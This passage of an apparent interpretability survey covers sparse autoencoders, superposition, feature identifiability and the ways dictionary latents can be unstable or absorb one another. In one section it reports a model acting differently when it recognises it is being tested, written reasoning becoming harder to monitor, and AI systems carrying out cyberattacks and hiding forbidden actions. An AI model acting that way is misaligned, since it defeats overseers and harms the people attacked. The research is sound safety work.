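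Gao and colleagues therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two with "bridges", small maps that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. This approach avoids replacing the dense model, but it brings back the problem of whether a learned translation is accurate. Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge can be seen as a sparse autoencoder.

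### Splitting neurons

*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) adds neurons without adding nonzero weights. The method replaces each neuron with several smaller ones and divides its input connections among them, so that no two share an input. Suppose a neuron has six inputs and two outputs, or eight weights in total. Splitting it in two leaves six input weights but doubles the output weights to four, which makes ten. Removing the two smallest weights brings the total back to eight.

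Splitting a neuron changes what the network computes. If one half of the inputs contributes 2 and the other −1, the original ReLU neuron outputs 1, while the two new neurons output 2 and 0. The network therefore needs further training, but it can now process the two halves separately.

The method improved accuracy, and splitting the inputs at random worked nearly as well as grouping them according to the task. Random splitting probably works because any split reduces collisions. If each input goes at random to one of two new neurons, two inputs from unrelated features are separated half the time, and with four new neurons they are separated three quarters of the time. But a random split separates related inputs just as often. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't require neurons that match concepts, and a network can benefit from less interference without becoming much easier to read.

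### Whether order has to cost performance

Sheppard and colleagues tried to get more orderly representations and better learning at the same time. They trained a second network, which they call a unified factored organizer, to compress the activations of the main network through a very narrow layer. The main network then had to reduce

L = L_task + λL_compression

where the second term is the error the organizer makes when it rebuilds the activations. The researchers put all activations on the same scale first, so the main network could not reduce this error just by making them smaller. They also trained the organizer only on the activations it already rebuilt best. Otherwise, it might have learned to accommodate irregular patterns instead of discouraging them.

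With this method, gradient descent produced butterfly networks with many more symmetrical neurons. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. In one version, many of the neurons were also redundant.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps around to 1. They used half of the 9,312 possible problems for training and the rest for testing. Such networks often memorize the training problems first and learn to solve new ones only much later, a delay known as grokking. With weight decay alone, the median network took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. Adding the best version of the organizer reduced the median to 8,000 steps.

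These figures count only the main network's training steps and leave out the compute used to run and train the organizer. In some versions, an organizer with fixed random weights also helped, cutting the median to 33,000 steps in one case. Part of the benefit therefore comes from forcing the activations through a narrow layer rather than from what the organizer learns about order. The experiments did not test whether the faster transformer was easier for people to understand.

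Still, the result counts against the idea that a more orderly representation always reduces performance. But modular division is a favorable case, because one exact rule covers every problem and a network that finds it no longer needs to memorize answers. Much of what a language model learns, such as names and dates, follows no such rule, so a penalty on irregular activations might make learning harder. Nobody has yet tried this method on a large language model.

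## What would count as a readable feature basis

Studies so far have measured readability in different ways. Bricken and colleagues had a person guess what each latent responds to, Gao and colleagues counted the connections in a circuit, and Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time and looked at the resulting picture. A network can do well on one measure and badly on another. Some of the disagreement about whether networks are readable is therefore about what a readable basis has to achieve.

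### Six claims about one feature

Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims that a researcher can make about a feature, beginning with the weakest. For the feature "text in French", the claims and some possible tests are:

- Representation: the activations contain information about whether the text is French. Some readout has to do better than a guess that ignores the activations.
- Accessibility: a stated type of readout, such as a linear one, recovers the feature to a stated accuracy on texts that the researcher did not use to fit it.
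- Identification: a method finds the feature's own direction from samples of activations, up to order, sign and scale. In a toy model, the researcher can compare the result with the true direction. In a language model nobody knows the true direction, so the claim depends on assumptions about the data.
- Substitution: the researcher replaces the activations with a reconstruction, and the model still predicts French text about as well as before.
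- Causal effect: turning the feature off partway through a French text makes the model switch to another language, and it does so through the later features that supposedly depend on this one.
- Prediction: the explanation is right about cases that nobody used to develop it. For example, the researcher says in advance what the model will do with French typed without accents, and which later features will be active.

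Some tests can give good scores even when a rare feature is missed. Suppose that 2% of texts are French. A readout that always answers "not French" is right 98% of the time but accounts for none of the variance, so Shi and colleagues measure accessibility by the share of variance a readout accounts for. Substitution has a similar problem. If a reconstruction omits the French feature and the model's loss on French text doubles from 2 to 4, the average loss over all texts rises only from 2 to 2.04. This 2% increase is smaller than the 2.9% in Tigges and colleagues' experiment with neurons. A test of the French feature therefore has to measure the loss on French text separately.

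The claims also don't strictly build on one another, because a researcher can read a feature accurately without knowing the direction that represents it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes that direction from the one a readout uses. Suppose that a layer represents "French" by (1, 0) and "formal" by (0.6, 0.8). A formal French text then gives (1.6, 0.8). A readout along the French direction gives 1.6, which is too high because formality adds 0.6. A readout along (1, −0.75) gives 1 for this text and 0 for a formal text in another language.

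But adding (1, −0.75) to the activations is the wrong way to make the model write more French. It raises the correct reading for "French" by about 1.56, but it also lowers the one for "formal" by about 0.94. A direction that reads a feature accurately can therefore be a poor choice for steering. Garg and colleagues proved that a feature's reading and steering directions can even be almost perpendicular, although this can't happen if both vectors have a length close to 1 and the readout is accurate.

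The views in the previous sections depend on different claims. The theory of superposition requires accessibility by definition. Dictionary learning also requires identification if its latents are supposed to be the network's own features and not just useful labels. Someone who reads neurons doesn't need to find the directions, because the architecture fixes them, but must show that short descriptions of the neurons predict what they do.

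Ramsey, Stich and Garon could accept that a person can read a proposition from the hidden units while the network processes it, but they denied that one stored proposition could have a causal effect of its own. Parameter decomposition requires a strict form of substitution, in which the network still works after the worst combination of removals. For Kumar and colleagues, substitution is not enough. Either of the two networks that draw the same skull could replace the other without changing the picture, but changing a weight has sensible effects in only one.

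### Readable by what

Whether a feature is accessible depends on how it is read out. Suppose a layer with m dimensions represents d features, of which at most k are active at once. Garg and colleagues asked how large m must be for one fixed linear map to recover every feature with an error below ε, whichever features are active.

A width of about (k² log d)/ε² is enough to keep the error below ε when at most k of the d features are active. An inactive feature picks up interference from each active one, so the error stays below ε if each contributes less than ε/k. Random directions overlap by less than μ when the width is about (log d)/μ², and setting μ to ε/k gives the width above.

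Garg and colleagues showed that no linear map can do much better, since the layer's width has to be at least about (k²/log k) log(d/k). If the layer is too narrow, every large group of features includes a pair in which one feature disturbs the reading of the other by more than ε/k. With so many such pairs, some feature is disturbed by at least 2k others, and at least k of those push its reading in the same direction. When those k are active together, the error exceeds ε.

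Sparse optimization needs much less. It looks for the simplest set of feature values that would produce the observed activations, and it can recover them exactly from a width of about k log(d/k). For a billion features, the formulas give:

| Active features (k) | One linear map, minimum | One linear map, sufficient | Sparse optimization, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800 | 2,100 | 180 |
| 100 | 35,000 | 210,000 | 1,600 |
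| 300 | 237,000 | 1.9 million | 4,500 |

These numbers use natural logarithms and omit all constant factors, including the dependence on ε, so they only illustrate how the requirements grow. Going from 10 to 100 active features multiplies the width needed for sparse optimization by about 9 and the minimum width for a linear map by about 44. The total number of features matters much less because it appears only inside a logarithm.

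The required width is quadratic because the linear map must work on every possible combination of features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) showed that if the feature directions are random, a width of about k log d is enough for a linear readout to succeed with high probability on any given input. The interference then mostly cancels. If 100 active features each shift a reading up or down by 0.01 at random, the total shift is typically about 0.1, compared with 1 in the worst case.

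The difference is large even with the constants included. For 100 active features among a billion, an error below 0.5 (enough to tell "on" from "off") and a 99% chance of success, Vompa's condition gives about 21,000 dimensions. The random construction of Garg and colleagues, which covers all combinations at once, needs about 3.7 million. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for a ReLU readout between covering nearly all random combinations and covering every possible one.

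Which figure applies to a language model depends on how its feature directions are arranged, and they are not random. In Prieto and colleagues' network, words that occur together had similar directions, so their interference added up instead of canceling. This helps as long as the usual associations hold. They don't hold in Vompa's example, "Christmas in July", which a model has to represent without being misled by the usual link between Christmas and December. The worst case matters more to someone who wants to catch rare behavior than to someone who wants good results on average.

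These results also explain why a failed linear probe (a linear readout trained to detect one named property) does not show that a feature is absent. In the earlier example of two features that share one dimension, a linear readout accounts for at most half of the variation in each. If each feature is on 5% of the time, a ReLU readout accounts for about 95%. In a more extreme hypothetical code, one unit is 0 for other languages and either 1 or −1, at random, for French. The best linear readout accounts for none of the variation in whether the language is French, but squaring the unit's value identifies French every time.

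A readout can also be too powerful. If the activations preserve the spelling of the text, a large enough second network can work out that the text is French even if the first network never does. This would support the claim that the first network represents the language, but it would be little evidence of what that network can use. A natural compromise is to allow only readouts that the network itself could perform. A neuron in the next layer can take a linear reading and apply a nonlinearity, as an SAE's encoder does. Garg and colleagues proved that adding a constant and a nonlinearity does not greatly reduce the width needed to cover every combination.

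Several layers together can recover features that a single readout misses, for example by reading in rounds. In the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, suppose only the first two features are active, at 1 and 0.4. A single ReLU readout gives 0.8, 0 and 0, which misses the second feature. Subtracting 0.8 times the first direction from the activation vector and reading again gives 0.3 for the second feature. Subtracting 0.3 times the second direction as well gives another 0.15 for the first feature, which brings the estimates to 0.95 and 0.3. One more round gives about 0.99 and 0.375, and the estimates keep approaching the true values.

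An ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates features in a single pass, so it cannot recover features that are packed too densely. Vompa built an SAE that refines its estimates over several rounds to recover them. Vompa also cites a proof that transformers can carry out this type of calculation. A language model could therefore use such features, though the proof does not show that trained models do.

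### How fine a feature has to be

A researcher who can read the features still has to decide what counts as one feature. A neuron that responds to French and Spanish represents one feature or two, depending on whether "Romance language" counts as a concept. Cammarata acknowledges that his figure of 90% depends on such choices, for instance whether to lump together closely related idioms in two languages. He doesn't think the choices matter much, and is more interested in why one neuron responds to several things. That is reasonable for someone studying how neurons develop, but the choices make his percentage hard to compare with anyone else's.

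One feature dictionary might have a single latent for French, and another might have separate latents for French law, French recipes and French poetry. All of these latents can have clear labels, so clear labels don't show which dictionary is better.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that researchers should judge a dictionary as a whole. Ideally, each unit would match exactly one concept, and each concept exactly one unit. Only a few units should be active on any one input, because nobody can use an explanation with a thousand terms. A dictionary that is too small has to leave out or merge concepts, while one that is too large will contain idle or duplicate units. But a dictionary is too small or too large only relative to a list of concepts at a chosen level of detail, and nobody has a complete list for a language model.

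The share of a dictionary that counts as readable also depends on whether researchers weight latents equally or by activation. In the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, the ten most frequently active latents, out of thousands, typically made up 7.8% of the total activation on an input. If those ten were the only unreadable latents in a dictionary of 10,000, 99.9% of the latents would be readable, but they would account for only about 92% of the activation. This difference matters in practice because Zhang and Wang found that the latents with the largest share of the activation were systematically harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest.

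A stricter standard is that the set of features must be canonical, which means unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its features divides into smaller ones). Zhang and Wang trace such requirements to several papers, including one by Leask and colleagues (2025), and object that researchers usually state them without first saying what the features are for. In their version, a unit only has to be atomic for the explanation at hand. "French" can then be a unit in an explanation of why a model changed language, even if a linguist would divide it into vocabulary and grammar.

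The sparsity penalty of an SAE can discourage atomic features. If the dictionary has room, the penalty favors a combined latent for French law, even though "French" and "law" are the simpler parts, because one latent can then be active instead of two. It favors extra latents around a circle for the same reason.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey proposed a different standard in 2024, under which the preferred dictionary is the one that gives the shortest description of the activations. As in information theory, the length of a description is the number of bits needed to send it. This includes the bits for the dictionary itself and, for each text, the names and values of the active latents.

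For example, suppose that every text is in one of ten languages and on one of ten subjects, with both features always equally strong. A dictionary can have 20 latents, one for each language and subject, or 100 latents, one for each combination. If the layer has 1,000 dimensions and every number takes 8 bits, the costs are:

| | Bits for the dictionary | Bits for each text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 separate latents | 160,000 | 2 × (4.3 + 8) = 24.6 |
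| 100 combined latents | 800,000 | 6.6 + 8 = 14.6 |

Naming one of 20 latents takes 4.3 bits, and naming one of 100 takes 6.6. The larger dictionary takes up 640,000 more bits but saves 10 bits on each text, so it gives a shorter total description once there are more than 64,000 texts.

Description length gives a definite answer without assuming a list of concepts, but the answer changes with the amount of text and the precision of the numbers. The shortest code also need not be the easiest to learn, since a person might prefer 20 labels to 100. This standard suits researchers who want a good summary of the activations, but those who say the latents are the network's real parts have to explain why those parts would change when someone collects more text.

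### Good enough for a task

Researchers can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring only that a basis help with a particular task. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering as their main goal and decided to measure progress by performance on "proxy tasks", such as finding the hidden goal of a model that someone else has trained. They recommend trying the simplest methods first and developing new ones only when those fail.

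The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations for a given sparsity, without knowing what error would be low enough to be useful. They learned more from testing SAEs on tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE latents would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from models, though they were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for. The team decided that this strength did not justify the effort the field was putting into SAEs.

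Nanda and colleagues also describe a case in which researchers needed only one direction in a model's activations with the right causal effect, and did not need to know what the rest of the model represented. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior was 0%, because the model often recognized that it was being tested. When the researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

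Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done much of the work on dictionaries, announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now puts more weight on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing model cognition at other levels of abstraction. The reasons include:

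- Current safety work needs interpretability to understand misaligned behavior, to catch it during training and use, and to anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.
- Models may be getting harder to monitor through what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers therefore want monitors that inspect the activations directly.
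- AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

These are reasons for urgency, and none implies that full decomposition is impossible. They also don't require a complete basis. A monitor needs only one accessible feature that stays reliable on new inputs, and an investigation needs only evidence about what caused one decision.

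Nanda and colleagues are more pessimistic about full decomposition. Their reasons are superposition across layers, the persistent errors of dictionaries, and self-repair, in which a model compensates for a part that researchers remove. They can't rule out that work on it will eventually succeed, and call it "one bet among several". Cammarata disputes this pessimism and attributes it to the belief that researchers have to untangle networks before they can study them.

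A commenter on the DeepMind team's post objects to choosing research by whether it will have an impact within about ten years. The commenter argues that this steers people away from important science, and that Newton or Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small steps. The first commenter's argument is a defense of basic science in general, so someone could accept it and still think that splitting networks into features is the wrong basic science.

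The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* gives a more specific reply. It argues that looking inside a model takes extra work, and that the pragmatic standard judges the results against methods that avoid this work by treating the model as a black box. Researchers then keep the methods that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. One example is tools that use a model to describe an activation in words. Nobody can trace which part of the activation led to the description, and the describing model may invent thoughts that the original model never had.

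Nanda and colleagues answer part of this objection by pointing out that a task can itself test understanding. In one experiment they cite, a team trained a model to have a hidden goal, and researchers who did not know the goal tried to discover it. Another such task is predicting how a model will respond to a new prompt or intervention, which is also the strongest claim on Shi and colleagues' list. But these tasks test only the questions someone thought to ask, and a full decomposition is attractive largely because it might reveal a mechanism nobody suspected.

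## Whether the data single out one basis

A full decomposition of a network would be more convincing if its features were identifiable, meaning that no other decomposition fit equally well. Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee identifiability, even in two dimensions.

Suppose a layer's activation vector on some input is (3, 1). If the features lie along the two axes, their values are 3 and 1. If they lie along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), their values are 2.83 and −1.41. Both descriptions reproduce the vector exactly, and so does any other pair of non-parallel directions. The same is true of every linear code h = Wf, where the columns of W are the feature directions and f contains their values. For any invertible matrix R, h also equals (WR)(R⁻¹f), so the directions WR with the values R⁻¹f fit equally well.

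Training does not remove the ambiguity. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) includes a theorem on linear autoencoders, which compress their input and rebuild it without a nonlinearity. All the best solutions keep the same subspace, but the training procedure determines which directions the network uses within that subspace. To choose between sets of directions, a researcher has to assume something about the features.

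### Independent features

One possible assumption is that the features occur independently. Suppose each of two features is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The four possible points are the corners of a square, and only the original axes give independent values. Along the diagonals, for example, every point has a value of 1.41 or −1.41 on one and 0 on the other. These values are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is nonzero the other must be zero.

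Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for such axes. It can find them by looking for the directions along which the data least resemble a normal distribution, since a mixture of independent features looks more normal than the features do separately. In the example, the kurtosis is 1 along the axes and 2 along the diagonals, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The method fails if the features are normally distributed. Two independent normal features of equal variance form a circular cloud, and any two perpendicular axes through it give independent values. The classical theorem therefore requires that at most one feature be normally distributed.

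ICA also requires the code to be linear. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello and colleagues (2019) showed why this matters. They proved that for any two or more independent, continuous features, infinitely many other sets of features have the same distribution, even though each new feature depends on all the old ones. One can construct such a set by stretching each feature until it is normally distributed, rotating the result and undoing the stretching. A model can generate the same data from either set, so nobody can tell from the data alone which set is right. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models and found no reliable way to identify, without labels, which ones had separated the features well.

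The theorem applies when the features are assumed only to be independent and any nonlinear function may map them to the data. Labels or restrictions on the function, such as the linear representation hypothesis, can restore uniqueness. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out dictionary learning, but any claim to have found the right features depends on whether the added assumptions hold.

Standard identifiability theorems also assume that the map from features to activations can be inverted. Superposition violates this assumption, because a linear map has no inverse when there are more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe a framework by Klindt and colleagues that fills this gap with results from compressed sensing, the theory of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements.

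### What sparsity adds

Sparsity helps because it restricts where activation vectors can lie. Suppose that ten features share four dimensions and that at most two are active on any input, with varying strengths. When two features are active, the activation vector lies in the plane that contains their directions, and there are 45 such planes. In four dimensions, two planes normally meet only at the origin, but two planes that share a feature meet along that feature's direction. With enough data, a researcher could find the planes first and then the directions where they meet. The data must be varied, because if two features always occurred together in fixed proportions, the researcher could not determine their separate directions.

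Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved that activations can single out one dictionary of features under certain conditions. They assume that the activations are exact sums of at most K out of M feature directions, that the directions are not too similar, and that every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied values. Then a dictionary with the same M and K must be the original one in a different order. No comparable dictionary can describe all the activations with fewer than K active features, and one with fewer than M features needs at least 2K active features for some inputs. For example, if the original dictionary has 10,000 features with at most 50 active, a dictionary of 9,999 features would need at least 100 active for some inputs.

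The need for varied values explains why, in the earlier example, 100 combined latents could describe ten languages and ten subjects more sparsely than 20 separate ones. Language and subject were always equally strong in that example. If a text could be strongly French and only slightly legal, a single latent for French law would no longer reconstruct it exactly. Real features are unlikely to combine as freely as the theorem requires. Peng and colleagues also point out that the theorem does not prove that such features exist, and that its conclusion is so strong that someone could take it as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

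Even if one dictionary is right, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may not find it. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) analyzed a simplified SAE with no bias terms and no sparsity penalty, whose encoder and decoder share their weights. They proved that its best solution is unique and recovers all feature values in the limit where two features are almost never active together. The proof of uniqueness also requires exactly as many latents as features.

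In one example, three features have the values 0.5, 1 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. The activation vector is therefore (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE gives the values as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the strongest feature looks weaker than the first. The latents have the right directions, and only the values are wrong. No readout could recover both 1 and 0.8 from their difference alone, so the error is due more to the overlap between features than to the SAE.

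Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found more serious problems in a wider family of methods that includes transcoders. When there are more latents than features, the reconstruction error can be zero even though no latent matches any feature. Training can also get stuck. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). One latent responds to both and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), while a second latent is dead. The total error is 1, and no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces it, although two latents could reconstruct both features perfectly. Restarting dead latents during training helps, and it lowered the final loss of an SAE that Tang and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

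On the positive side, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one SAE variant recovers all the features of a statistical model, even when the features outnumber the dimensions. Nobody knows how well a language model's activations meet the proof's assumptions, and the same is true of the theorem of Peng and colleagues.

### How the penalty can move a feature

The sparsity penalty can favor a wrong dictionary even when the right one reconstructs the data perfectly. Chanin and colleagues derived the simplest case, called absorption, which Shi and colleagues set out in detail. Let feature 1 be "starts with S" and feature 2 be "is the word *short*", so that feature 2 occurs only together with feature 1. Both have the value 1 when present, and their directions w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and of length 1. An SAE with two latents can use the following vectors, where δ is any number from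 0 to 1:

- The S latent reads along w₁ − δw₂ and writes w₁.
- The "short" latent reads along w₂ and writes w₂ + δw₁.

On other S-words, only the S latent is active, and it correctly writes w₁. On "short", the S latent has the value 1 − δ and the other has the value 1. Together they write (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁, which is w₁ + w₂, so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The penalty, however, falls as δ rises. If 4% of words are other S-words and 1% are "short" (both numbers are made up), it changes as follows:

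| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S latent on "short" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Short" latent on "short" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty on "short" | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Average penalty per word | 0.06 | 0.055 | 0.05 |

At δ = 1, the S latent does not activate on "short", and the other latent has absorbed its share. Requiring every direction to have length 1, as Bricken and colleagues did, does not prevent this, because the penalty on "short" still falls from 2, though to 1.41 rather than 1.

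The derivation compares only dictionaries of this form, so it does not prove that the best dictionary overall absorbs features. It also requires the two features to be equally strong. If "short" had the value 2 on some input while "starts with S" had the value 1, the S latent would need the value 1 − 2δ. This is negative when δ is above 0.5, and a latent cannot be negative, so the reconstruction would fail. Peng and colleagues allow such values in their theory, which is how they avoid absorption.

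Chanin and colleagues found a real case in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. A latent for words beginning with S was fairly accurate overall but did not activate on "short", while a latent for that word did. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to the average wrong letter, roughly a 400-fold drop in relative probability. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the first-letter direction from the "short" latent, which is good evidence that this latent had absorbed the letter.

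Average absorption rates across many dictionaries reached about 0.35, but they depend on three thresholds that the researchers set by hand, and the tests cover only first letters. Absorption is hard to notice from examples because every word that activates the S latent may begin with S, which makes its label look right even though the latent misses some S-words.

A penalty can also favor extra latents. Makelov and colleagues generated data from two round clusters of points in 100 dimensions, so the only true features were membership in one cluster or the other. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower total of reconstruction error and penalty than the best dictionary with two. This held for every penalty weight up to about 7 and would have held with more data. The larger dictionary probably did better by describing some of the random scatter within each cluster. So a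 larger dictionary splitting one latent into several does not show that the network makes the same distinctions.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs of increasing size converge on one set of features. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2, and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. A latent that improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction contributed information that SAE lacked, while one that made the reconstruction worse duplicated information already there.

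Both kinds of latent occurred. For example, the SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. On text where this latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.59, about twice as much as the larger SAE's, so smaller SAEs are incomplete.

In the larger SAEs, the problem was instead that directions could be broken down further. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 latent directions in one of their dictionaries. It represented each direction as a sum of about four entries from a list of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein, for instance, became a combination that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

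If these parts are the real features, then larger SAEs combine features as well as adding missing ones, and no SAE size gives a set of features that is both complete and indivisible. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions. It also described the dictionary rather than the model, which might well represent Einstein as a single feature.

Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs of different sizes vary but explain it differently. They proved that, under their assumptions, a dictionary that is too small still contains the most common features if it allows the right number of features to be active at once. Larger dictionaries should keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAE with 4,096 latents had a close match in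 every larger one. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to splitting should return when the dictionary is large enough. In one of the models, this happened with the latent for inputs that start with "a". The table gives the share of inputs on which the best such latent was active:

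| Latents in the SAE | Inputs starting with "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" responded to most of these inputs instead. The researchers also allowed the larger SAEs more active latents, up to 128 instead of 32. When they gave the smaller SAEs the same limit, the dip disappeared, so much of the splitting may come from requiring too much sparsity.

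These results weaken the case that SAE features are arbitrary, at least for common features. But 70% of 4,096 is about 2,900 directions, or 2% of the largest dictionary. The test does not show whether the rest of that dictionary would reappear in a still larger one. Embedding models may be an easier case than the residual stream of a language model, and Peng and colleagues leave the residual stream for future work.

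### Different random starts

A more direct test is to train the same SAE twice from different random weights. Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 SAEs with 3,072 latents each and found that 94% of the latents had a match, defined as a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found much less agreement between larger SAEs, using a stricter rule that required both the encoder and the decoder vectors to match. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

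Much of the gap comes from the type and size of the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agreed less, and that SAEs with an L1 penalty, like those of Leask and colleagues, agreed more than TopK SAEs. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One detected abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the other dictionary had nothing similar. Across nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in no other run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

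Some of the disagreement may come from too little training. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, an SAE for Gemma-2-2B reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents strictly matched those of the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the two sets of features eventually agree as the data grow, but only by assuming that the features are identifiable.

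In the largest study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the same GPT-2 activations. About 52% of the latents in a run reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Training on more data, up to 10 billion tokens, did not remove the disagreement, and the unstable share leveled off at around 8%.

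Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which were active less often and mostly responded to punctuation or fragments of words. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well. Stability therefore provides information about the trained model that a good description does not.

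### Stable subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues fitted a subspace to the unstable latents of one run and found that it described those of the other runs almost as well. Unstable latents are therefore not simply noise. Their directions seem to differ from run to run but lie within roughly the same subspace.

An artificial example shows how this can happen. The researchers placed 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 in general positions and 20 crowded into a single plane. Across runs, SAEs almost always recovered the first 80, but a latent for one of the crowded features reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any vector in a plane can be written as a combination of any two non-parallel directions in it, so the data provide little evidence of which of the 20 features produced it. Peng and colleagues' theorem rules out such crowding by requiring that directions not be too similar,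 even in combination.

The GPT-2 result is less striking than the artificial one because the unstable latents occupied, by the researchers' measure, about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, and subspaces that large tend to overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises in this way. But their explanation fits the curved features described earlier. Two dictionaries can cover the same circle with latents at different angles, and Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and colleagues found much better agreement on whole curves than on single directions. For such features, a researcher may be able to identify the circle even if no particular set of latents is the right one.

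### Repairs and what remains

Bussmann and colleagues (2025) proposed nested dictionaries, called Matryoshka SAEs after the Russian dolls. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations on its own. The smallest might contain the first thousand latents, the next the first four thousand, and so on. If the S latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent is not, the S latent has to stay active on "short", because nothing else in that dictionary can represent the S. In tests on first letters, nesting cut the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05.

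Nesting does not solve the wider problem. Shi and colleagues point out that it imposes a hierarchy in advance and doesn't show that the model uses one. The innermost dictionary is also narrow, and narrow dictionaries tend to merge features that often occur together. In an artificial test by Tang and colleagues with 1,000 known features, a Matryoshka SAE recovered 83.7% of them, compared with 84.9% for an ordinary TopK SAE.

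Tang and colleagues tried another approach, tying some latents to directions the researcher already knows. This raised the TopK SAE's recovery of the remaining features to 87.6%. On the embeddings of an image model, recovery rose from 0% to 24%, but there the "true" directions were just averages over the images in each category. The method also needs some correct features to start with, and a language model doesn't come with any.

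Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs and kept those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the resulting dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one, and its latents were much more reproducible.

However, reproducible latents can still be wrong. If the penalty is lower for a dictionary in which the latent for "short" absorbs the "starts with S" feature, every run may learn the same wrong latents. In the GPT-2 study, SAEs with an L1 penalty were the most stable type, with 76–81% stable latents, but L1 is also the penalty used in the derivation of absorption. Dictionaries can also agree because they started alike. Shi and colleagues describe one method that was more stable because every run began with the same directions, and the advantage disappeared when the starts were independent.

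### Whether neurons avoid the problem

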